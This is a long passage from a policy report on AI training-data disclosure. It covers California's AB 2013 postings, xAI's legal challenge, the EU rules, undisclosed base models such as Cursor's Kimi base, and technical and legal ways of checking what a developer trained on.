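Shen and colleagues and Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, describe how the companies handled several of the items. The table groups personal and consumer information together.

| Item | Company | What it posted |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | OpenAI | Public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data |
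| Sources | Anthropic | Data it collects from the web and data it obtains commercially from others |
| Copyright | Google | Datasets "may include or reference" protected material, which it uses under licence or as the law allows |
| Copyright | Anthropic | Training data "may include" material that others have rights to, as is standard in the industry |
| Personal or consumer information | OpenAI | It takes steps to reduce personal information, and users can opt out of training |
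| Personal or consumer information | Google | Some datasets include one or both |
| Personal or consumer information | Anthropic | Datasets may include consumer information if the web pages or acquired data contain it |

Google's statement on personal and consumer information is the clearest of these, because Google admits that some of its datasets contain it. But the statement covers all of Google's generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube to Gemini, so a reader cannot tell which product it describes. The law requires developers to say whether their data includes protected material, and "may include" does not answer that, since a developer could write it without looking at its data.

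OpenAI's list of sources closely matches the sentence it published about GPT-5 in 2025, before California's disclosure law applied. The additions include synthetic data and a statement that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. Its later EU summary for GPT-5.5 was more specific but received only a C+ for transparency.

### A document that looked machine-written

Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's posting the most detailed of the three and the only one that tried to address every item. Johnston noticed that its layout resembled documents written by Anthropic's model, Claude, and that the file's title began with "[DRAFT]". Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed all of it as AI-generated. Its makers say it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, so Johnston infers that the document is 99.99 per cent likely to be AI-written. That figure isn't exact, because the likelihood also depends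 on how common AI-written documents are, but the result is still strong evidence.

Using Claude to draft a legal notice breaks no rule, and Johnston cared more about whether the content was good. Johnston's answer to whether the document meets the law's purpose is "an obvious no". Lawmakers wanted the public to understand what developers train on, but Johnston learned from the document only what was already common knowledge about the industry.

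Johnston also doubts that Anthropic's disclosure meets the law's minimum requirements. Anthropic gave the number of data points as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of between 10,000 and a million. Johnston's example, Meta's Llama 3, used 15 trillion tokens, which supports the lower end of that range. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, its newest public model at the time, did not contain them. Anthropic also did not say when it first used its datasets.

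The document also does not mention the pirated book collections that came to light in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, or the company's project to obtain and scan huge numbers of printed books. Anthropic could reply that a high-level summary does not need such detail, or that the scanned books count as data from commercial suppliers. Either way, Harrow Lane would learn more from the court case than from the disclosure.

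Johnston criticizes the law, saying it requires trivial dates but no account of dangerous material in the data. Johnston also thinks that Anthropic's document may be the best of its kind, and that OpenAI's and xAI's have many of the same faults.

### Little sign of enforcement

Sokhansanj (2026) noted in January, in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, that Attorney General Rob Bonta had neither issued guidance nor begun to enforce the law. In March, The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. At the end of November, Popular AI still described enforcement as a possibility.

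Companies have therefore complied with AB 2013 on time but disclosed very little. This evidence covers only four developers, which are among the most closely watched in the world, and smaller ones may have posted nothing. The postings could be vague because nobody checks them or because the law allows vagueness. Both conditions held throughout the law's first year, so the evidence from that year cannot separate the two explanations. If Bonta challenged a single posting and other companies then rewrote theirs, that would be good evidence that checking matters.

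### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now operates as SpaceXAI, sued Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a disclosure of its own, which named broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI said that this revealed no trade secrets but that full compliance would.

According to the law firm Goodwin's summary of the complaint, xAI argues that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals are not using. It says that disclosing the number and types of data points, how the datasets serve the model's purpose, or sources more specific than "the Internet writ large" would destroy the value of its secrets. xAI argues that this amounts to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the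 First Amendment, and is too vague for a company to know what to disclose.

Sokhansanj thinks xAI's property claim could be helped by the law's coverage of models going back to 2022, because companies built some of them before they had any reason to expect a disclosure requirement. California's SB 53, a separate law on AI safety, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. But OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened xAI's case by posting general statements without apparent difficulty. If Bonta accepts those statements as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces anyone to reveal a secret.

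On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while xAI's case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI won only on its right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. On trade secrets, Bernal found that xAI had described the industry in general and never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

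xAI came closest on free speech. The outcome of that claim depends largely on how strict a test the courts apply.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, at this early stage |
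| Relaxed review of commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and the burden is not undue | California, on appeal |

Bernal treated the summaries as probable commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law goes further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech grounds. As Loring (2026) points out, he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

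### The appeal

xAI appealed in March. In its opening brief it argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which cannot justify compelled speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries help people to compare systems and to see where a system's biases might come from. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

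Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting California in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), calls for a relaxed legal test for laws that spread accurate information about products. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), researchers who joined a brief from the Center for AI and Digital Policy warned that keeping training data secret can hide the fact that a model has already seen test questions.

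The ingredient-label comparison flatters the postings so far. A label that matched them would list "plant products, some of which may be nuts".

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger other laws that require AI developers to disclose information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. Supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer they thought such a ruling was unlikely.

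At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the court rules, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

California's lawyers have told the court that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, which weakens xAI's claims about trade secrets and compelled speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also stressed how little a developer has to reveal. But if the court upholds the law on that reading, Bonta will find it harder to argue later that a posting like OpenAI's is too general.

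## Whether developers disclose the models they build on

Neither California's disclosure law nor any of the four best-known pledges requires a company that further trains someone else's model to name that model. Many new models start from an existing one because training from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Most disclosure happens on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, and it is optional there.

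### How developers make one model from another

Developers usually build on a base model by copying its weights and training them further on new data, which may range from a few thousand examples to trillions of tokens. In a variant called upcycling, the developer uses the base model's weights to initialize a larger model, then continues training.

A developer merges two or more models by combining their weights, typically as a weighted average. If a particular weight is 0.8 in one parent and 0.2 in the other, a 70:30 merge sets it to 0.62. Merging needs no new data, so all of the merged model's knowledge comes from its parents.

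In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model learns part of what the existing model learned, even if the developer copies none of the existing model's weights.

The owner of a base model wants to know who has used it because its licence may set conditions. Business customers may have rules about which countries their suppliers' software comes from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a safety reason. If somebody finds a hidden vulnerability or unlawfully copied data in a base model, everyone using models derived from it needs to be told. Harrow Lane Press, the fictional publisher, would want to know which products were built on a model trained on its novels.

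### What developers put on their model pages

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Developers can add a description, called a model card, and name the base model in a separate field. Hugging Face does not verify what they enter.

Model cards have become more common. An early study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, analysed 32,111 documentation pages and found that 44.2 per cent of models had a card. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that by 2025, 67 per cent of 1.86 million models had one. But half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. When a model and the parent model it was derived from both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long. About 30 per cent of the derived models' cards contained a phrase such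 as "automatically generated".

Fewer developers name a base model. Horwitz and colleagues, whose work Bin Adil and Aamir cite, found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of models on the site, and had to inspect the largest model families by hand to fill in missing links. Some developers of the models without a documented parent trained from scratch, and others may have named the base only in the card's text, so not all of them were hiding a parent.

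Developers often leave out their training datasets too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, almost all of which had at least one "like" from a Hugging Face user. They could link 26 per cent of the models (39,942) to a dataset named by the developer or by the developer of an earlier model in the chain. An older study of 159,000 models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found disclosed training datasets for 14 per cent. The newer figure does not establish an improvement, because it counts datasets named for earlier models and leaves out most models without likes.

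### How licence terms disappear

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 15 per cent of the pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. The most common replacements for it were the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, neither of which contains such limits. A company that relies on the new licence could break Google's terms without knowing they exist.

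More licence terms disappear when programmers put models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 35.5 per cent of the links from model to application, the project replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Projects kept licences written for AI models in only 0.4 per cent of cases. These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches, because a project may download the model only when it runs, and programmers may choose any licence for their own code. But the project's users still get no warning of the model's restrictions.

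Even permissive licences usually require anyone passing on the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled with one of three common permissive licences lacked the full licence text. By contrast, 74 per cent of applications on GitHub included both the text and the notice. Among applications using a model that had both, only 5.75 per cent preserved the model's copyright notice.

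Dataset licences are unreliable too. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), a study by legal and AI experts, traced the origins and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections. According to Jewitt and colleagues' summary, many datasets had no explicit licence, and hosting sites had listed some under looser terms than their creators intended. A developer that copies the licence from a hosting site can therefore disclose the wrong one in good faith.

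### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". Cursor did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic. The requested model's name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model.

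Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, quickly confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi model. He said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to disclose the Kimi base "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor had done substantial work of its own, but customers did not know that Composer 2 also depended on Moonshot's model and therefore on its training data.

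Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that allows commercial use. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the licence requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. It also reports that Moonshot staff publicly questioned Cursor's compliance after finding that Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 split text into tokens identically. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). That agreement may have set different terms, so it is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence.

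VentureBeat suggests that Cursor stayed silent because investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and a Chinese base could worry some business and government customers. Disclosure usually earns a developer some goodwill, but naming the base might have damaged Cursor's reputation. After the discovery, Cursor had little reason left to stay silent. It was open about the base of its next model, Composer 2.5, though *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor added as undisclosed.

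### Huawei and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had developed and trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub, arguing that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

HonestAGI took the weights that determine which earlier words a model attends to and measured how widely they varied in each layer. This gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last, which the group compared between models. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also tested models with known parents. One was a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one, and its curves still resembled its parent's. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that HonestAGI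 also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's released code.

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said the team had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This could account for the copyright notice, but not for the correlation. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder.

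The correlation is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, applied the same measure to a wider set of models. Scores for independently trained pairs overlapped heavily with scores for pairs from the same product series, even around 0.92. They rescaled their scores, so the comparison with 0.927 is rough. Still, a single high correlation cannot settle whether Huawei copied Qwen, and the question remains open.

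Qwen2.5-14B has an Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could legally have built on it as long as it kept the notices and marked its changes. The dispute was mainly about whether Huawei had truthfully described how it made its model.

In an earlier case, in June 2024, outsiders found that the team behind Llama3-V had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) recount in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that one clue was the model's ability to read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. Few independently trained models would have that ability. These discoveries depended on somebody having the time and knowledge to look, so the known cases are weak evidence of how many developers keep a base model secret.

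### The EU rule on modified models

The EU's training-data form is stricter than the pledges or California's law. A company that changes an existing model enough to become the provider of a new one must name the model it modified and link to that model's summary, if there is one. If it trained on the output of another general-purpose model on the market, it must name that model too.

Under the European Commission's notice, the rest of its summary covers only the data used for the modification. This is partly reasonable, because Cursor could not describe data that only Moonshot has seen. But a reader has to follow the links back to the original model, and any missing summary leaves a gap. If Cursor had to file a summary for Composer 2, a reader would also need Moonshot's. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no summary from Moonshot.

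The law allows some gaps in disclosure. A summary of the training data for a model from before August 2025 is not due until August 2027, so a company that further trains such a model can comply in full while the public learns nothing about the data behind the original. A company whose changes are too small to make it a provider does not have to publish a summary.

A similar rule covers different versions of a company's own model. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab did not know whether OpenAI had built Sol from Luna. If it had, the lab thought OpenAI might not need a separate summary unless the two models differed significantly.

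The Commission's notice is stricter. One summary can cover two models if its contents would be the same for both, but it should name each model. Otherwise, the second model needs its own summary, which can cover only the additional training data and should link to the first summary. Either way, a summary should name Sol. The lab plans to treat such models as separate in future assessments.

### Testing for a hidden parent

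A tester can compare two models by their answers alone. Nikolić and colleagues give a suspect model and its possible parent many short, random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts with obvious continuations, because almost any two models would agree on those. They then repeat the comparison with unrelated models, called controls, to measure how much agreement to expect by chance.

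If the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400, the gap of 120 is more than five times the random variation expected from that many prompts, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 420 and 400, the test would be inconclusive, because the suspect must agree with the possible parent significantly more than with every control.

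Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it identified were correct. The second figure partly reflects the mix of models, because 383 of the 531 in the larger collection were derived from others. If most of the models had no parent, a larger share of the identified pairs would be false. Heavy further training can hide a real link, and two independent models built for the same speciality can look related.

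Testers have more evidence when they can download both models. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods for detecting derived models on a standard collection. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes the collection as 149 models made from seven base models, with 13 kinds of modification. The table shows how many derived models each method caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

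| Method | What it compares | Derived models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Reactions to small changes in the input | 37% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 63% |
| HuRef | The weights directly | 94% |
| HonestAGI's method | How much weights vary in each layer | 99% |
| Zhang and Goldstein's method | The numbers that represent each token | 100% |

Zhang and Goldstein ran the comparison in which their own method scored highest. The scores also depend heavily on the test set. HonestAGI's method scored almost perfectly, but Chen and colleagues found it much less reliable with other kinds of pairs.

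Bin Adil and Aamir turned several of these ideas into a public tool. It takes about two minutes and reads only samples of a model's weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the 15 gigabytes of a typical small model. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and found no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 75 per cent, and its false-match rate as high as about 3 per cent.

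The tool can also estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parent models. Because a merge is close to a weighted average, the tool looks for the proportions of the possible parents that best reproduce the merged weights. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, it estimated 37, 35 and 29. The tool needs a list of possible parents, and its estimates are misleading if a parent is missing from that list.

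Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation if no weights were copied. A developer can also disguise copied weights, for instance by rearranging them in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, though some methods can still detect copying after simple rearrangements. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular parent.

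These tests would have been little help with Composer 2. Cursor had not released the model's weights, and Nikolić and colleagues tried their output test only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

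## Checking disclosures from outside

An outsider who doubts a developer's account of its training data can test the model, sue for the developer's internal records, or rely on an auditor the developer lets in. Testers can often recognise the base model a product was built from, because it leaves traces in billions of weights. A single novel among trillions of words of training data leaves much fainter traces.

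### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and they usually predict text they have trained on slightly better than text they have not. The tester feeds in a text, measures the model's prediction error, and reports a match if it is low enough.

A model may have low error on a text it never trained on if the text is easy to predict, such as a novel full of stock phrases. The strongest tests correct for this by training many comparison models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the model being tested resembles.

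Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well membership inference can detect whether a text was used in training. The score is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen used text above a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 128 comparison models per test, scores for six sizes of model ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Doubling the number of comparison models barely raised them. The test did better when a model was trained on its data more than once. In one experiment, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a model was trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once.

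Outsiders checking whether a commercial model was trained on a particular text usually have only the finished model and cannot train others to compare it with, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). Without comparison models, the results are worse. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues tried such tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters and did barely better than chance. They attributed this to the size of the training data, most of which a model trains on about once, and to the many near-copies of texts in it.

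Earlier studies had reported scores of 0.8 and above, but they mostly compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it. Das and colleagues showed that a program could score highly on such a comparison without consulting the model, by using clues such as a mention of a 2023 storm to tell old text from new.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, finds the tests markedly more effective on data from further training than on data from the original training run. Harrow Lane Press, the fictional publisher with 900 novels, would therefore have a better chance against a company that had further trained a base model on a few thousand books than against the developer of the base model.

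### What a flag is worth

Suppose a developer trained on 100 of 1,000 books, and a test flags 30 per cent of the books used in training and 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not used | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Before the test, each book had a 10 per cent chance of being in the data. Being flagged raises that to 77 per cent, because 30 of the 39 flagged books were used. Not being flagged lowers it only to 7 per cent, because the test missed 70 of the 100 used books. A developer therefore could not cite a clean result as proof that its summary left nothing out.

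A flag is less reliable when the developer used fewer of the books. If the developer had used only 10 of the 1,000, the same test would produce 3 true flags and about 10 false ones. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of unused books, the original example would give 30 true flags and about one false one. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge a test by how many used texts it catches while wrongly flagging at most one unused text in 1,000. Most tests at the time did badly by that standard.

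The example also assumes that the tester knows the error rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody outside the company can know them for a commercial model. To measure how often a test wrongly accuses a developer, the tester would need copies of the same model trained without the text. Harrow Lane might try using its unpublished drafts as a comparison, since no developer can have seen them. But once a novel is published, reviewers quote it and fans summarise it online, so a model may predict it better than a draft even if the developer never copied the book.

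Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests of whether a text was used in training often flag unused texts that resemble used ones. A developer would probably raise this in court, and they describe a company that discredits an auditor by showing the judge how often it happens. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, show that somebody who can tamper with the training data can push a test's accuracy well below chance.

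### Testing a whole collection

A test too weak to show whether a model was trained on one particular book may still show whether it was trained on a collection of a thousand. Suppose texts used in training score on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than unused ones. Comparing the scores of two single texts would reveal almost nothing. But if 1,000 suspect texts had all been used, their average score would exceed that of 1,000 texts known to be unused by about 4.5 times the random variation expected between two such averages.

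*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applies this idea by combining several membership tests and comparing the two groups. With 1,000 texts, the method correctly distinguished the parts of a public collection used to train a 12-billion-parameter model from the unused parts, and it gave no false positives when both groups were unused. The study counted a result as positive if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. That is a lenient threshold for an accusation, though many of the true positives were far less likely to occur by chance.

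For this test, Harrow Lane would need unused novels that closely match its published ones. The researchers got theirs by splitting one collection at random, but a publisher has no such split. If its unpublished manuscripts are weaker or more recent than its published books, the test may detect that difference rather than training use. Zhang and colleagues' objection about quotations and reviews also applies here.

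### Planted texts

Publishers can avoid unknown error rates if they act before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site add a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, the site measures how well the model predicts the real number compared with the other numbers the site could have drawn.

If the model never saw the article, the number the site drew is no more likely than any other to be among the model's 1,000 best-predicted. There are a billion possible numbers, so the chance that it is among them is one in a million. In general, if the real marker must rank in the top *k* to count, the chance of a false accusation is at most *k* divided by the number of possible markers. This calculation requires no knowledge of the developer's data or methods.

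It is hard to get a model to remember a marker. Mapmakers used to draw fictitious streets to catch copiers, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried the same idea in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They hid invented passages in 7,500 public-domain books and included the books in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Passages repeated 100 times in a book were not detectable. Passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

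A trap that works, with 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, would roughly double the length of the average book in the study, which had 98,000 tokens. Meeus and colleagues suggest spreading traps across a large body of text, such as a newspaper's archive, or hiding them in web pages where readers cannot see them. Developers also routinely delete duplicate passages, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps that vary slightly from copy to copy.

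The main drawback for Harrow Lane is timing. Planted texts can protect its next novel, but 900 unmarked ones are already in circulation.

### When a model recites a book

The most persuasive technical evidence that a model was trained on a text is that it can reproduce the text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt to make four commercial models reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. All four produced thousands of words nearly verbatim.

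| Model | Longest nearly verbatim passage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 words |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 words |

A model would not reproduce 9,000 words of a novel by chance. But the result does not show where the developer got the text, and Harry Potter is among the most copied books in the world. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 1.3 per cent of the book. The same test might extract nothing from a Harrow Lane novel that sold 2,000 copies, even if the developer had trained on it.

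Short recitations are weaker evidence that a model was trained on a text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected passages for which it could produce the next 25 tokens word for word when given the first 25. They deleted those passages from the data and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model could still complete up to 40 per cent of them.

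For every surviving passage that the team looked up, they found near-copies in the data that the deletion had missed, such as another version of a famous quotation, so the new model had not invented these passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, about 1 per cent survived, mostly predictable patterns like counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that many of the passages a small model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate. These findings don't cast doubt on the Harry Potter result, because 25 tokens is fewer than 20 words.

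Liu and colleagues' second experiment raises more serious problems for disclosure. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones or by switching letters between upper and lower case. After a little further training on these copies, the models could reproduce the originals. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could do this when half the tokens were random. A developer that had trained on garbled copies of Harrow Lane's novel could therefore tell Harrow Lane that the novel was not in its data, and a search for the novel's sentences would confirm the answer.

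### Commitments made before training

Outside tests try to recover facts that the developer could have recorded as it went along. Cryptography can make such a record hard to fake. A program computes a short code from a file, called a hash, which changes if even one letter of the file changes. A developer can publish the hash of its dataset without revealing the data. If it later shows an auditor a different dataset, the hashes will not match. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) recommends this approach over releasing the data, and stresses that somebody must timestamp the hashes so that the developer cannot create them afterwards.

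A developer that publishes a hash of its training data can't later change what it says it used, but it could still train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "Proof-of-Training-Data", which would convince a checker that particular data produced particular weights. The most rigorous versions prove that every training step was computed correctly without revealing the data, but they are very slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that one such system takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 is 100,000 times larger, so if the time grew in proportion, one step could take about 28 hours, and training takes many thousands of steps.

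*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with further training, where a developer may change only a small added part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this, and its proofs fail if the developer uses data that its declared policy forbids. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these methods hide the data but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

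Liu and Sharma's own system needs much less computation because it checks only a sample of the training steps. As the model trains, a program records fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after each step, and links the records in a chain so that nobody can edit them undetected. It also reruns a random 1 per cent of the steps to check whether the declared data produce the recorded change in the weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

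Sampling catches large frauds more easily than small ones. If a developer cheats in *k* steps, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 63 per cent for 100 steps and over 99 per cent for 500. Harrow Lane's 900 novels contain about 117 million tokens. The model that Meeus and colleagues used trained on about 15 million tokens per step, so a developer could fit all the novels into eight undeclared steps with only an 8 per cent chance of being caught. Rerunning a quarter of the steps would raise that to 90 per cent but take much more computation.

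Only the developer can set up such a system, and only before training starts, so it can't be used for existing models. It also can't check models that customers can reach only through an online service, which include most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Shen and colleagues note in their review of these methods that a trivially altered copy of a text gets a completely different hash, so Liu's garbled novels would pass the check. A record of which files a developer used also can't show whether the developer paid for them.

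### What court records showed

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Three groups of authors have used discovery to look for information about AI developers' data that the developers had not published.

| Company | What it had published | What emerged in court |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | In February 2023, that the first Llama model trained on Books3, a named collection of books; for later models, only "publicly available sources" | Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries, including LibGen, to train Llama |
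| Anthropic | In 2024, that Claude 3 learned from public web data, data from third parties, paid contractors' work and data it generated itself | Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books, and had also bought and scanned printed ones |
| OpenAI | In 2020, that GPT-3 trained on two book collections, which it called Books1 and Books2 without describing them | OpenAI had deleted both collections |

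Neither Meta's later statement nor Anthropic's was plainly false, because anyone can download a book from a pirate library, which makes it "publicly available" in the literal sense. But no reader would have learned from either statement what the court records contain, and the authors needed a judge's help to get that information.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on 13 authors' books was fair use, an exception to copyright. He stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their work, and that other authors might win. The 13 authors received nothing, but their separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them survived.

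*Bartz v. Anthropic* ended differently. In the same month, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In the $1.5 billion settlement that followed, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books and to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement also produced a public list of titles that authors and publishers could search, which no disclosure law requires. Harrow Lane could have looked up its 900 novels in an afternoon. If all of them had qualified, the settlement would have paid about $2.7 million for them, before legal fees and the authors' portion. A title's presence on the list shows that Anthropic downloaded the book, but doesn't show whether a particular Claude model trained on it.

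The list was also far shorter than the pirated library. A book qualified only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered the copyright in the United States in time. Anthropic had downloaded about 15 files for every book that qualified. Many were duplicates, but others were books whose owners had never registered the copyright. Lawsuits cover only data whose owners sue, and people whose forum posts or family photographs are in a dataset rarely have a claim large enough for a lawyer to take.

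In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where the data still existed, the two sides agreed in 2024 that representatives of the authors suing OpenAI could examine training data at its office, on a computer with no internet connection, under rules that kept them from taking copies away. This is close to the full access in Shen and colleagues' scheme, but it is limited to a few people who must keep what they see confidential. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who only searches for an author's sentences would miss translations, paraphrases and garbled copies.

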